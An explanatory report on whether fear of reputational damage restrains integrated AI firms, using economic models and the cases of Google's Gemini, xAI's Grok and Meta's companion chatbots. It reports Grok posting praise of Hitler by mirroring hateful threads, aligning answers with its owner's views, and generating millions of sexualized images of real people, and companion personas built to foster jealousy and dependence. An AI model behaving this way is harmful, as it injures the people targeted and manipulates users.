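# Reputational damage and AI risk-taking at xAI and Meta: Grok and the companion chatbots

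## Why was reputation expected to restrain AI firms with many products?

Reputational damage is the loss a company suffers when the people who deal with it think worse of it and act on that. People who think about AI safety often count this risk as a safeguard, because they expect a company that fears a scandal to test a chatbot for longer and hold back its riskiest features. The reasoning seems to apply most to companies with many products, since a scandal in one product can hurt the others.

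xAI and Meta are the two companies that critics most often hold against this reasoning. xAI is Elon Musk's AI company. Its chatbot, Grok, posted praise of Hitler in July 2025 and produced sexual images of real people the following winter. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and its internal rules allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Both firms have offered companion chatbots, which have a persona and serve for friendship, romance or role-play. Both also had a great deal besides a chatbot to lose. Whether they count against the reasoning depends on what exactly it predicts.

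### How the brake works

The reputational brake is the restraint a firm shows because it expects to lose money, staff, partners or customers if the public disapproves of its conduct. For the brake to work, an AI product must first do harm, for example by producing a racist message or accusing someone of an invented crime, and the harm must become public. Those who deal with the firm, such as users, advertisers, government buyers, investors and staff, must then withdraw. Finally, whoever decides what the firm releases must feel the loss badly enough to hold back the next time. A firm can also learn this lesson with less harm to itself by watching a rival go through it.

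Reputation won't restrain a firm if any step in this sequence fails. Often only one user sees what a chatbot produces, so the harm may never become public. Customers may disapprove but stay because their friends are on the same network or the rival product is worse. The decision-maker may be too rich or too stubborn to change course because of the loss. But sometimes every step does happen. In 2018 Google dropped Project Maven, a US Defense Department contract that involved using AI to identify and track potential drone targets, after its employees protested, according to *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal report that Fox Business republished in 2023.

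Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, examined when a seller will keep a promise that no court will enforce. In their model, buyers cannot check quality before they pay, so a seller can make a quick gain by charging for good work and delivering bad. Buyers share all their information with one another for free, and a seller who cheats once loses all future sales of the better product. Sellers in a perfectly competitive market will still always cheat, because the price only just covers their costs and they lose no profit by losing future sales. Honesty is more profitable only if the price sufficiently exceeds the costs the firm could recover by leaving the business.

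A seller keeps its promise if honest trade is worth more to it than cheating. Let H be the profit from one period of honest trade, C the profit from one period of cheating, and r the interest rate per period. Honest trade continues indefinitely, so its profits are worth H/r today. Cheating earns a profit only once, and that profit is worth C/(1 + r) today. Honest trade is therefore worth more if C/H is less than (1 + r)/r. At an interest rate of 5%, that limit is 21, so the seller gains from cheating only if one period of it earns more than 21 times as much as one period of honest trade.

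Klein and Leffler compare a firm's investment in its name to collateral that the firm forfeits if it cheats. Money spent on signs or advertising serves as collateral because the firm cannot recover it once customers leave.

Some of their assumptions matter for AI. They assume that managers maximize wealth and place no value on honesty for its own sake, which excludes scrupulous managers, as well as owners who will pay to do as they like. They also assume that everybody hears about cheating. Where news spreads poorly, or uninformed new customers keep arriving, the gain from cheating rises. A chatbot that earns little, and whose owner does not expect it to earn much later, provides hardly any collateral.

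### What other products add

A firm can in effect use an older, profitable product as a bond for the quality of a new one. Wernerfelt (1988), in *Umbrella Branding as a Signal of New Product Quality*, described how this works in umbrella branding, where a firm sells several products under one name. If a new product carries an established name and turns out to be bad, buyers may conclude that the old product is bad too, and the firm loses on both. A firm that knows its new product is poor would therefore do better to keep the good name off it, so buyers can put some trust in the name, provided the firm has enough to lose on the old product.

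In AI, the argument concerns integrated firms, which own several linked businesses, such as AI models, data centres, a social network and the products that include the AI. A scandal in one product can harm the owner's other products, an effect called reputational spillover. Fear of this harm should make an integrated firm more careful than a start-up with a single app.

The reasoning about branded goods does not apply quite as directly to AI. In both economic models, the customer gets the bad product and then stops buying. When an image generator depicts a real person without consent, the victim may never have been a customer, and the customer who requested the image may have got exactly what he asked for. Reputation then restrains the firm only if other people, such as advertisers or other users, care about harm to strangers.

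There is some evidence on the size of spillovers, mostly from more ordinary products. In *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*, Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2009) studied the American toy recalls of 2007. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission issued 276 recalls of toys and other children's products that year, up from 152 the year before, and most of the toy recalls were for lead. The study compared monthly sales of infant and preschool toys from 2005 to 2007. When a manufacturer had recalled a toy, its Christmas sales of that type of toy were about 30% lower. Its other types of toy suffered no extra loss, and even sold better than the toys of manufacturers without any recalls. Manufacturers without recalls sold about 25% less than in 2005, so competitors bore much of the damage. The journal version (Freedman, Kearney and Lederman 2012), under the same title,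 also reports large losses across the industry and no evidence of spillover to a manufacturer's dissimilar toys.

Freedman and colleagues could not determine why the recalls did not hurt demand for the other toys. Parents may see no link between different kinds of toy, or they may not know that Mattel makes Fisher-Price toys. Or a big manufacturer may spend money to repair its reputation and steer buyers towards product lines that were not recalled. The pattern still led the researchers to the uncomfortable inference that a large enough firm may not lose much demand through a recall.

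The evidence from cars is more mixed. Sullivan (1990), in *Measuring Image Spillovers in Umbrella-Branded Products*, found that the Audi 5000's problems with sudden acceleration hurt demand for other Audi products. Earlier work on car recalls, which Freedman and colleagues cite, found no such loss for a manufacturer's other cars. Rasmusen (2016) mentions a case closer to Sullivan's, in which a new product failed under an established name and existing customers then bought less of the parent brand.

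So a shared name and similarity between products seem to matter. If they do, a scandal could spread easily from a chatbot to a search engine that answers the same questions, but seems less likely to spread to satellite internet.

### An illustrative calculation

A small model helps to keep the pieces apart. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A firm holds a feature back when

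p × w × (D + sV) > G

Here p is the chance that the feature causes a scandal, D is the damage to the product itself, V is the value of the owner's other businesses, and s is the share of V that the scandal would destroy. G is what the firm gains by releasing the feature, and w is the weight the decision-maker gives to the loss, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (counted in full).

Suppose releasing a chatbot feature would gain a firm $0.2 billion but carry a 20% chance of a scandal that does $0.5 billion of damage to the chatbot business. If the chatbot is the firm's only product, its expected loss is 20% of $0.5 billion, or $0.1 billion, which is less than the gain, so it releases the feature. If the firm also has other businesses worth $100 billion, and a scandal would destroy 1% of their value, the potential damage rises to $1.5 billion and the expected loss to $0.3 billion. The firm then holds the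 feature back, even though it is no more dangerous than before.

It takes little to reverse the decision again, as the last two rows of the table show.

| Situation | Expected loss, as the decision-maker weighs it | Gain | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot only | $0.10 billion | $0.20 billion | Release |
| Other businesses worth $100 billion, s = 1%, w = 1 | $0.30 billion | $0.20 billion | Hold back |
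| The same, but w = 0.5 | $0.15 billion | $0.20 billion | Release |
| The same, but s = 0.1% and w = 1 | $0.12 billion | $0.20 billion | Release |

The break-even points are about 0.67 for the weight w and 0.5% for s, the share of the other businesses that a scandal would destroy. An executive could hardly know in advance whether that share would be 0.3% or 0.7%, so two careful people in the same firm could reach opposite decisions about the same feature. The weight depends more on who decides. A founder who controls the votes can act on a low w for years, while a hired chief executive might lose the job for doing so.

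Owning other businesses can also raise the gain from release, G, because a chatbot that keeps people on the firm's social network longer earns money there too. Competition raises G further, since a firm that waits after a rival has released something similar may lose its place in the market. In the example, a decision-maker who counts the full spillover would still release the chatbot if the gain were above $0.3 billion.

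The formula leaves out that firms can also spend money on guardrails, which are the training, filters and rules that stop an AI product from producing certain content. Guardrails lower p, which may make the feature worth releasing after all. Concern for reputation can therefore lead a firm to release a duller product without withholding any feature.

### Tay, LaMDA and Gemini

In 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter to learn from its conversations with users. Within 24 hours it was posting racist messages and expressing sympathy for Hitler, as Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* recalls. Microsoft withdrew it. After Tay, some Google employees worried about similar risks in a chatbot their own company was developing, Fox Business reports.

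Google called that chatbot Meena and later LaMDA. Two of its researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, pressed for a public demonstration, but Google's leadership refused. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on the project, said the chatbot did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. Other people familiar with the company said that, after years of controversy over its AI work, executives also worried that a public demonstration could harm Google's reputation and its search advertising business. Search advertising brought in most of the nearly $283 billion in revenue that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had in 2022. That risk is very close to the sV of the formula. Google's caution also lost it both researchers, who left in late 2021 and founded Character Technologies, whose software lets users create chatbots that play characters.

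After OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, Google employees asked at a staff meeting whether their company had missed its chance. CNBC's report of the meeting, which Newsio (2022) reposted, contains the clearest statement by decision-makers that concern for reputation was slowing their company down. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI division, replied that Google had similar technology but that a mistake would do it more harm, because people have to trust the answers they get from Google. Dean spoke of "reputational risk" and said that Google was moving "more conservatively than a small startup". Google's search engine had billions of users at the time, while ChatGPT had just reached one million.

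The statement is unusually direct, but it deserves some suspicion. Dean and Pichai were explaining to worried staff why a start-up had got ahead of them, and concern for users' trust is a flattering explanation. Dean also said that the technology was not yet good enough for a broad rollout, which would give even a firm with no reputation to protect a reason to wait. Grant and Metz, in a New York Times article that month, pointed to another motive: a chatbot that answers in a few sentences gives people less reason to click on advertisements, and advertising had made up more than 80% of Google's revenue the year before.

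Google's caution, whatever its mix of motives, did not last. Management had already declared a "code red" over ChatGPT, and Pichai had reassigned teams to develop and release AI products. On 6 February 2023, less than two months after CNBC's report, Google announced that it was testing a chatbot called Bard, based in part on LaMDA. The company said it wanted Bard in testers' hands even if it wasn't perfect, according to Fox Business. Google had been cautious partly because of its search business, but it sped up once a rival threatened that business.

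Meta's record from 2022 looks similar. Three months before ChatGPT came out, Meta released a chatbot called BlenderBot, to little excitement. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023) quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist: "The reason it was boring was because it was made safe". In November Meta put out a demonstration of Galactica, a language model for scientific work, and took it down three days later, after scholars complained that it generated unreliable information (Axios, *In AI arms race, ethics may be the first casualty*, 2023). Fortune (2023) linked this experience to Meta's silence in the following months about putting generative AI into Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp. In January 2023, someone could reasonably have cited Meta as evidence that concern for reputation restrained such firms. Axios was already warning that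 both Meta and Google could become less cautious as they tried to show that they had not fallen behind.

A year later, in February 2024, Google added a feature for creating images of people to the Gemini app, as Bard was now called. Users soon found that it produced inaccurate historical pictures, sometimes replacing white people with people of other races. Google switched off the generation of people about three weeks after the launch. On 23 February, Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense. He also described the Gemini app as "separate from Search, our underlying AI models, and our other products". Freedman and colleagues had suggested that toy manufacturers have a reason to keep their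 brands apart in the public's mind when one of them is in trouble, and Raghavan's description reads like an attempt to do the same with Google's products.

Alphabet's shares still fell by as much as 4.4% the following Monday, cutting its market value by more than $70 billion, according to Bloomberg News' *Alphabet drops during renewed fears about Google’s AI offerings*. Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout* reported a fall of 5.4%, or $96.9 billion, since the pause, while the S&P 500 lost 0.3%. If Alphabet had moved with the index, it would have lost about $5 billion. If the whole difference were lasting spillover, s would be about 5%, ten times the break-even point in the example above.

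That reading overstates how much reputation restrains firms. A few days of share prices are too little to separate the effect of the pictures from everything else investors were thinking about, and the fall came after Google had paused the feature, so it can't have caused the pause. Ben Reitzes, an analyst quoted by Bloomberg News, warned that people might come to see Google as "an unreliable source for AI" just as search was about to change. His worry was about Google's competence, and investors might not react the same way to a product that worked as its owner intended but that much of the public found repellent.

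### xAI and Meta as test cases

Musk founded xAI in 2023, and it became an integrated firm through two acquisitions. xAI acquired X, the social network formerly called Twitter, effective 28 March 2025. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, acquired xAI effective 2 February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a preliminary prospectus for selling shares to the public, gives both dates. SpaceX later renamed the AI business SpaceX Super Intelligence. So when Grok praised Hitler, its owner also had a social network whose reputation could be damaged. By the spring of 2026 the same group was launching rockets and selling Starlink satellite internet, and in June it was preparing to offer about 556 million shares at an expected $135 each, or roughly $75 billion. Musk also runs Tesla, a separate carmaker, and is its public face.

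SpaceX restated its past accounts to include X and xAI because the three companies were under common control when they merged. Musk had a stake in the reputations of all three before the mergers, so even in 2025 the other businesses were part of what he personally could lose.

Meta's businesses are more closely related than SpaceX's. In 2025 and 2026 Meta owned Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and Threads, and almost all of its revenue came from advertising. It trained its own AI models in its own data centres. Its assistant, Meta AI, ran in the social apps and in its own app. Meta also sold virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses. A parent who objected to one of Meta's chatbots would very often find it in an app the family already used. If spillover depends on similarity and a shared name, Meta had more reason to fear it than SpaceX did.

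Either firm would be a counterexample only if it had valuable businesses at risk and its leaders knew of the danger, or had been told of it, but went ahead and kept going after the harm was public. A scandal alone is not enough, because the formula allows for bad luck. A firm that accepts a 5% chance of scandal will still have one about one time in twenty. Google, for example, was embarrassed by Gemini's pictures and quickly withdrew the feature, much as one would expect of a firm that feared for its reputation.

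The reason for going ahead matters too. If the leaders judged correctly that a scandal would leave the other businesses untouched, the expectation about integrated firms rested on a false premise. If the other businesses did stand to suffer and the owner was willing to bear it, the expectation failed because of w, and it might still hold for a firm under different control. The reason the firm finally stopped is also evidence. If it retreated after advertisers or users left, reputation did restrain it, but late. If it began to retreat only when a regulator threatened a ban, the retreat would owe more to the law than to reputation.

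## How did Grok come to praise Hitler, and what did xAI do about it?

xAI introduced Grok in November 2023 as a chatbot with fewer inhibitions than its rivals. In xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023), the company advertised "a rebellious streak", answers to "spicy questions" that most other AI systems reject, and live knowledge of the world through X. A chatbot that reads posts on X and replies to them in public will come across a good deal of hatred, so much depended on how xAI told it to respond.

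### The disputes before July 2025

Grok's first big political dispute came from an ordinary mistake about ballot deadlines. On 21 July 2024, within hours of Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race, Grok generated the false claim that the ballot deadline had already passed in nine states. Only paying subscribers could use Grok then, but people shared the claim in posts that reached millions. In a letter to Musk, the Minnesota Secretary of State (2024) and his counterparts in four other states complained that Grok had kept repeating it until 31 July. They asked X to direct voters to CanIVote.org, a site run by election officials, as OpenAI already did with ChatGPT. Fernando (2024) reported that X changed the chatbot after receiving the letter.

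Other chatbots make such mistakes too. Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of the answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). However, xAI chose to set loose restrictions on pictures of politicians in the image generator that Grok gained in August 2024.

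Two disputes in early 2025 concerned the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot before any user writes to it. Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI told Fortune (2025) that developers can use it to change a chatbot's behaviour quickly, without a full update. In February, users found a line in Grok's prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI removed it once users pointed it out. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, also quotes Babuschkin as saying that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet".

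Babuschkin thought the system had worked because anyone could read the prompt and catch the problem. But if his account is right, a single employee could change Grok's public answers about xAI's owner, and the company relied on outsiders to notice.

In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked it about baseball, animals or taxes. Czopek (2025) points out in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that there is no evidence of organized killings of white farmers in South Africa. On 15 May, xAI announced that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt. It promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to stop employees from changing them without review. Many people suspected Musk himself because the change was made at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, but the time is weak evidence that he was responsible.

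In May, Grok also posted that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. So by the summer, xAI's leaders knew that a small change to Grok's instructions could make it post offensive falsehoods to a large audience, and they had publicly promised to control such changes.

### The week of the Hitler posts

Musk thought Grok was too conventional. In June he accused it of "parroting legacy media" and asked X users for statements that were politically incorrect but "nonetheless factually true", which he planned to use in training. The replies that Czopek collected included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that Michelle Obama is a man. It is unknown whether xAI trained Grok on any of the replies.

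On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". Over the holiday weekend the company added two lines to the public prompt, instructing Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated.

Users soon noticed that Grok had shifted to the right. When asked whether electing more Democrats would be bad, Grok said yes and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. *No, Grok, No*, by the AI commentator Zvi, reproduces replies that went further, in which Grok presented Jewish film executives as a group whose influence on Hollywood "some view as subversive". Zvi places these before the worst of the posts.

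At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated the software behind Grok's replies on X. The next day a troll account called Cindy Steinberg insulted children who had died in a flood at a Christian summer camp in Texas. Grok responded with posts linking Jewish surnames to "anti-white" activism. When a user asked which historical figure would be best suited to deal with the problem, it named Adolf Hitler, and in another reply it recommended camps. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a character in a 1992 video game, and generated violent sexual fantasies about a political figure in Minnesota.

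Users had provoked many, but not all, of these replies. In a later letter to Musk, members of Congress wrote that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour (*Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2025).

At about 6 p.m. Eastern time on 8 July, Grok's account called the posts "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration". An hour later it announced that xAI was removing them and had taken action to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". xAI temporarily limited Grok to replying with pictures. Linda Yaccarino resigned as chief executive of X the next morning without giving a reason, so her departure can't be attributed to the scandal.

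On 9 July, Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please", which put much of the blame on users. He later blamed a "system prompt regression", meaning that an old fault had returned, PC Gamer reported. The full apology came late on Friday 11 July Pacific time, or early on 12 July Eastern time.

### xAI's explanation

When somebody tags Grok on X, the software sends the model its instructions and posts from the thread, and the model writes a reply. According to the apology, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update of 7 July had unexpectedly added old, discarded instructions. To find the lines responsible, xAI removed parts of the instructions and ran experiments, and it named three. The first described Grok as plain-spoken and "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second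 told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its answer. The third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

In a thread full of hatred of Jews, following such lines meant producing more of it, though in a friendly thread they might lead only to harmless banter. xAI said that Grok had prioritized matching the earlier posts over responding responsibly or refusing. Each hateful reply also became part of the thread that Grok's next reply was supposed to match, so the effect could compound.

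Some outside evidence fits this account. xAI said the update was live for 16 hours, which would put its end at about 6 p.m. Eastern on 8 July, just when Grok's account began to disown the posts. Zvi noted that, by all reports at the time, the public Grok misbehaved but the one in the private tab behaved normally. If new training had caused the posts, both would probably have misbehaved, unless they ran on different models.

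But the explanation is incomplete. An update late on 7 July can't account for the replies about Hollywood if those came earlier, as Zvi's timeline suggests. Outsiders also can't check most of the explanation. Nate Persily, a Stanford law professor, complained in the Washington Post's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to ‘tell like it is.’* (2025) that there was "zero visibility" into how companies build these models to perform. Publishing the prompts on GitHub was of limited help if another piece of code could add instructions to them.

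### Was the prompt enough?

Several experts doubted that the system prompt caused Grok to praise Hitler. Solomon Messing of New York University, who once worked at Twitter, told Engadget in *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that a change in training was more likely. He would have expected a company to teach its model not to produce hate speech after the initial training on large amounts of text, or at least to run a second program to catch hateful output. He said relying on one prompt to prevent Nazi rhetoric would be like attaching a plane's wings "with duct tape". Zvi was confident that the prompt's line about political incorrectness would not have had the same effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

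The two men spoke before the apology, and they were discussing a different instruction from the ones xAI later blamed. Telling a model to copy the tone of a hateful thread is far more dangerous than allowing it to make well-substantiated but unpopular claims. But both men were still right about the missing protection. A model with thorough safety training would probably have refused to copy that tone, and a working filter would have stopped the posts before anyone saw them.

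Cooper (2025) offers a deeper explanation, which is that training a model in one kind of antisocial behaviour may bring out others. Researchers had found that a model trained to write insecure computer code also began to praise Hitler and tell users to kill themselves. Cooper and the AI researcher Andreas Schou argue that something similar happens when a company pushes a model to be "anti-woke". In the text models learn from, rejecting polite norms often goes together with racism and cruelty, so a model trained to reject those norms may also become racist and cruel.

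Cooper's theory is plausible, but it remains a guess about Grok. Nobody outside xAI has shown that the company retrained the model in that direction just before July, and retraining would not obviously explain why the problem ended after 16 hours. The theory could still help explain why Grok's behavior was so easy to trigger.

In June, Musk had complained of "far too much garbage in any foundation model trained on uncorrected data", as quoted in Raw Story's *'Far too much garbage'*. A foundation model is the large general model on which a chatbot runs. He was complaining about Grok's political answers, but if he believed the training data was that bad, he had more reason to be careful about loosening Grok's instructions.

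The New York Times tested how far instructions alone can move a model. The Decoder reported that by 11 July, xAI's updates had pushed Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the newspaper's questions, especially those about government and the economy. Answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee quoted by Zvi, wrote that a developer can tell a model to be right-wing, but its deeper habits remain and the result is a "clownish insecure bundle of internal contradictions". He said that doing it well would take thousands of tasteful examples in training.

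### Accident and choice

The return of the old instructions was probably an accident. It is hard to see what xAI could have gained from MechaHitler, and the company shut the replies down within a day. Snoswell nevertheless argues in *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?* that Grok's behaviour seemed to come at least partly from its design, unlike the racism of Tay, Microsoft's 2016 chatbot, which was an unintended result of user manipulation and poor safeguards.

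The evidence supports him. Someone at xAI had written the discarded lines for an earlier version of Grok, and the company had just added a similar but milder line to the public prompt. xAI also let Grok publish replies automatically under its own name. On 8 July the company announced that it had now acted to block hate speech before Grok posts, which suggests that it previously had a weak filter or none. By its own timeline, xAI noticed the bad replies that morning, but Grok kept posting until about 3 p.m. Pacific time, at least three hours later.

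Engadget reported that xAI had deleted the line about politically incorrect claims from Grok's public prompt after the Hitler posts. But the line was back in the revised prompt that The Decoder describes in *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, now with a demand for "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". The revised prompt also allowed Grok to ignore users who tried to force a partisan answer. xAI evidently wanted to keep Grok provocative but make it harder to manipulate. That is a reasonable repair if manipulation was the main problem, but xAI kept the choice that made Grok riskier than its rivals, which was to make it provocative.

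The incident therefore fits only part of what the reputational argument predicts. xAI responded quickly to public disgust by deleting posts, suspending replies and apologizing. But the earlier scandals had not made it careful enough to prevent this one, even though the May incident was a clear warning and had cost the company little to fix.

### What xAI released next

xAI launched Grok 4, its next model, on the evening of 9 July, about a day after the posts. It had planned the release before the scandal and did not postpone it. Musk called the model "better than PhD level at everything" and did not mention the antisemitic posts, according to TheWrap's *Musk Debuts New ‘Superhuman’ Grok 4 AI Update*. xAI also planned to put Grok in Tesla cars the following week, as *Musk’s Grok 4 launches one day after chatbot generated Hitler praise* reported. That meant attaching Grok to another of Musk's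 businesses while the scandal was still in the news. A week after the posts came the companion chatbots, among them Ani, an anime-style girlfriend, and in the same days the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI.

Grok 4 soon had problems too. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web, found jokes about the previous week and answered "MechaHitler". It also sometimes searched for Musk's opinion before answering questions about contested subjects. xAI explained that the model knew xAI had made it and was trying to align its answer with the company's. Willison noted that xAI changed the prompt to require independent analysis. The company conceded that editing the instructions was not enough, writing in a comment in the prompt that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works" (The Decoder (2025)).

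Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch "reckless" because xAI had published no system card, the report in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Futurism reported that Boaz Barak of OpenAI made the same complaint and added that the companions seemed to amplify the worst existing problems of emotional dependence. Both work for competitors, which is a reason for some caution, but anyone could check that the report was missing. Nolan (2025) reports in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI had also agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to be open about its models' abilities and risk assessments. Google and OpenAI had published some of their own reports late.

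Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Such tests typically check whether a model could, for instance, help someone make a biological weapon, so they would not necessarily have caught a chatbot that copies the tone of neo-Nazis.

On 21 July, 16 members of Congress from both parties asked Musk what tests xAI ran before updating Grok, what had happened to the checks promised in May, and whether anyone had seen signs of antisemitism before the July release. They also objected to putting Grok in Teslas. xAI later published its first model card and a risk management framework. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* criticized one of the framework's standards, which allowed xAI to release a model if it was dishonest less than half the time on a certain test. The Future of Life Institute,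 a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, gave xAI a failing grade in its July 2026 index and moved it from fourth place to seventh, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the same index.

### Did Grok get better at handling antisemitism?

The largest comparison comes from the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organization that fights antisemitism. Its researchers held more than 25,000 conversations with six models between August and October 2025. ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) covers three kinds of material: traditional anti-Jewish claims, anti-Zionist claims and extremist narratives. The researchers presented this material in five ways, including survey questions, longer conversations, documents to summarize and images to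 interpret. They imitated ordinary users and did not try to trick the models. Human and AI evaluators graded the answers.

Grok came last with 21 points out of 100. Claude scored 80, ChatGPT 57, DeepSeek 50, Gemini 49 and Meta's Llama 31, according to the news service JNS.

The ADL gave high marks to models that refused harmful requests and explained why. A model could lose points for neutrally summarizing an antisemitic document, as the user had asked, without offering a counterargument. Grok's score of 21 therefore does not mean that it produced antisemitic material in 79% of its answers. Scores in the anti-Zionist category also depend on where one draws the disputed line between hostility to Israel and hostility to Jews.

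Grok did very well on survey questions about anti-Jewish and anti-Zionist claims, but it scored zero in five of the 15 combinations of material and format, according to Gizmodo's *The CEO of the ADL Said Elon Musk Is the ‘Henry Ford’*. So it could usually reject a prejudice when asked about it directly, but often failed to when the prejudice was part of another task. This resembles the excessive compliance Musk had complained about in July, although the test can't show that the cause was the same.

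The ADL began testing only after the July incident, so its index has no earlier score to compare with Grok's 21 points. A poor score need not lead to a scandal, since Llama came second from last without any public outcry like the one over MechaHitler. Grok may have drawn more attention partly because it posts its answers on X, where anyone can read and share them, while most people use other chatbots in private.

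## Why did Grok produce sexual images of real people on such a scale?

Grok's public replies did far more harm once they could include altered photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, estimates that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images on X between 29 December 2025 and 8 January 2026, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Many of the 3 million were nonconsensual intimate images, meaning sexual or nude images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent.

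xAI could plausibly blame the Hitler posts on an update that went wrong for 16 hours. The images had a longer history. xAI had been moving towards sexual content since the spring of 2025, and people inside and outside the company had warned what might happen.

### How xAI turned to sexual content

The fullest account of these decisions is a February 2026 Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. It draws on internal documents and on interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, as well as people familiar with Musk's thinking. Some of those interviewed spoke anonymously, and Musk, xAI and X did not respond to detailed requests for comment. Former employees may hold grudges, so the documents deserve more trust than the recollections.

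In the spring of 2025, xAI sent a waiver to its human data team, which helps shape Grok's responses, asking them to accept exposure to "sensitive, violent, sexual and/or other offensive or disturbing content". The reporters obtained a copy, and two former employees confirmed receiving it. The waiver alone proves little, because content moderators also see such material, usually to remove it. But a manager recalled that the team soon had to listen to users' sexual conversations with Grok, some of them from Tesla cars, while training it to take part in them. Human resources also told the team to ask job candidates if they were comfortable with explicit material.

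xAI changed its rules for labelling too. Hundreds of "AI tutors" label Grok's outputs, and the company uses the labels to improve the model. At first it advised several teams to skip sexual material so that Grok would not learn how to make it. By the summer of 2025 it had dropped that advice, according to two people, and one person who worked with the image generator reported hearing that it was fine to label AI-made nudes.

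The same worker said users had often asked Grok to undress people since that spring, and estimated that it complied about 90% of the time. The figure is one person's impression, but the account means somebody at xAI was looking at such requests at least six months before the scandal. Twelve workers described coming across explicit material in training, including requests for sexual abuse images of children, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire as Grok chatbot flagged for NSFW*.

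Musk wanted people to spend more time with Grok. After he left his government post in May, he was constantly at xAI's offices and sometimes slept there. Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that he championed a measure called "user active seconds" in meeting after meeting. It tracked how long people spent talking to the chatbot. He was also bothered that Grok was dozens of places below ChatGPT in the app rankings. A firm that measures success by time spent has a reason to add anything that prolongs a conversation, whether or not it helps the user.

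Ani, the anime-style companion chatbot that xAI released in July 2025, fits that aim closely. The reporters obtained its instructions from the source code of Grok's website. xAI instructed Ani to expect the user's undivided adoration, be extremely jealous and possessive, and be sexually forward. Another companion's instructions called for a connection that would leave users "wanting more right now". These instructions are better evidence than anyone's memory of a meeting, and they show that xAI deliberately used sex and emotion to hold people's attention. However, Ani is a fictional character, and a company can sell a flirtatious chatbot without letting users make sexual images of real people.

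Grok's image and video generator, Grok Imagine, has a setting called spicy mode that permits sexual content. xAI released Grok Imagine on 4 August 2025 and made it free for everyone three days later. A journalist at The Verge got nude videos of a famous singer on her first try, without specifically asking for nudity. That month, Musk posted that spicy modes had helped earlier technologies such as VHS succeed.

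At the time, xAI did not offer spicy mode for real photographs that users uploaded. Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI’s “Grok Imagine”* (2025), which fifteen organizations sent to American law enforcement officials and the Federal Trade Commission in August, described removing that limit as "a small moderation choice that can be made at any moment". The organizations predicted that removing it would lead to a huge number of nonconsensual deepfakes.

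### Safety staff and their warnings

For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had two or three people, according to two of the Post's sources, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams. The xAI team's job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, so a larger team with the same job might not have spent any time on sexual images of real people.

A few senior people held most of the other responsibility for safety, and three of them announced in early December that they were leaving. In the CNN report *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*, Gold identifies them as the head of product safety, the leader of the post-training and reasoning safety team, and the person in charge of Grok's personality and behaviour. Around the same time, Musk held a meeting where he "was really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok Imagine, according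 to one source. Gold does not report that the three left because of the meeting.

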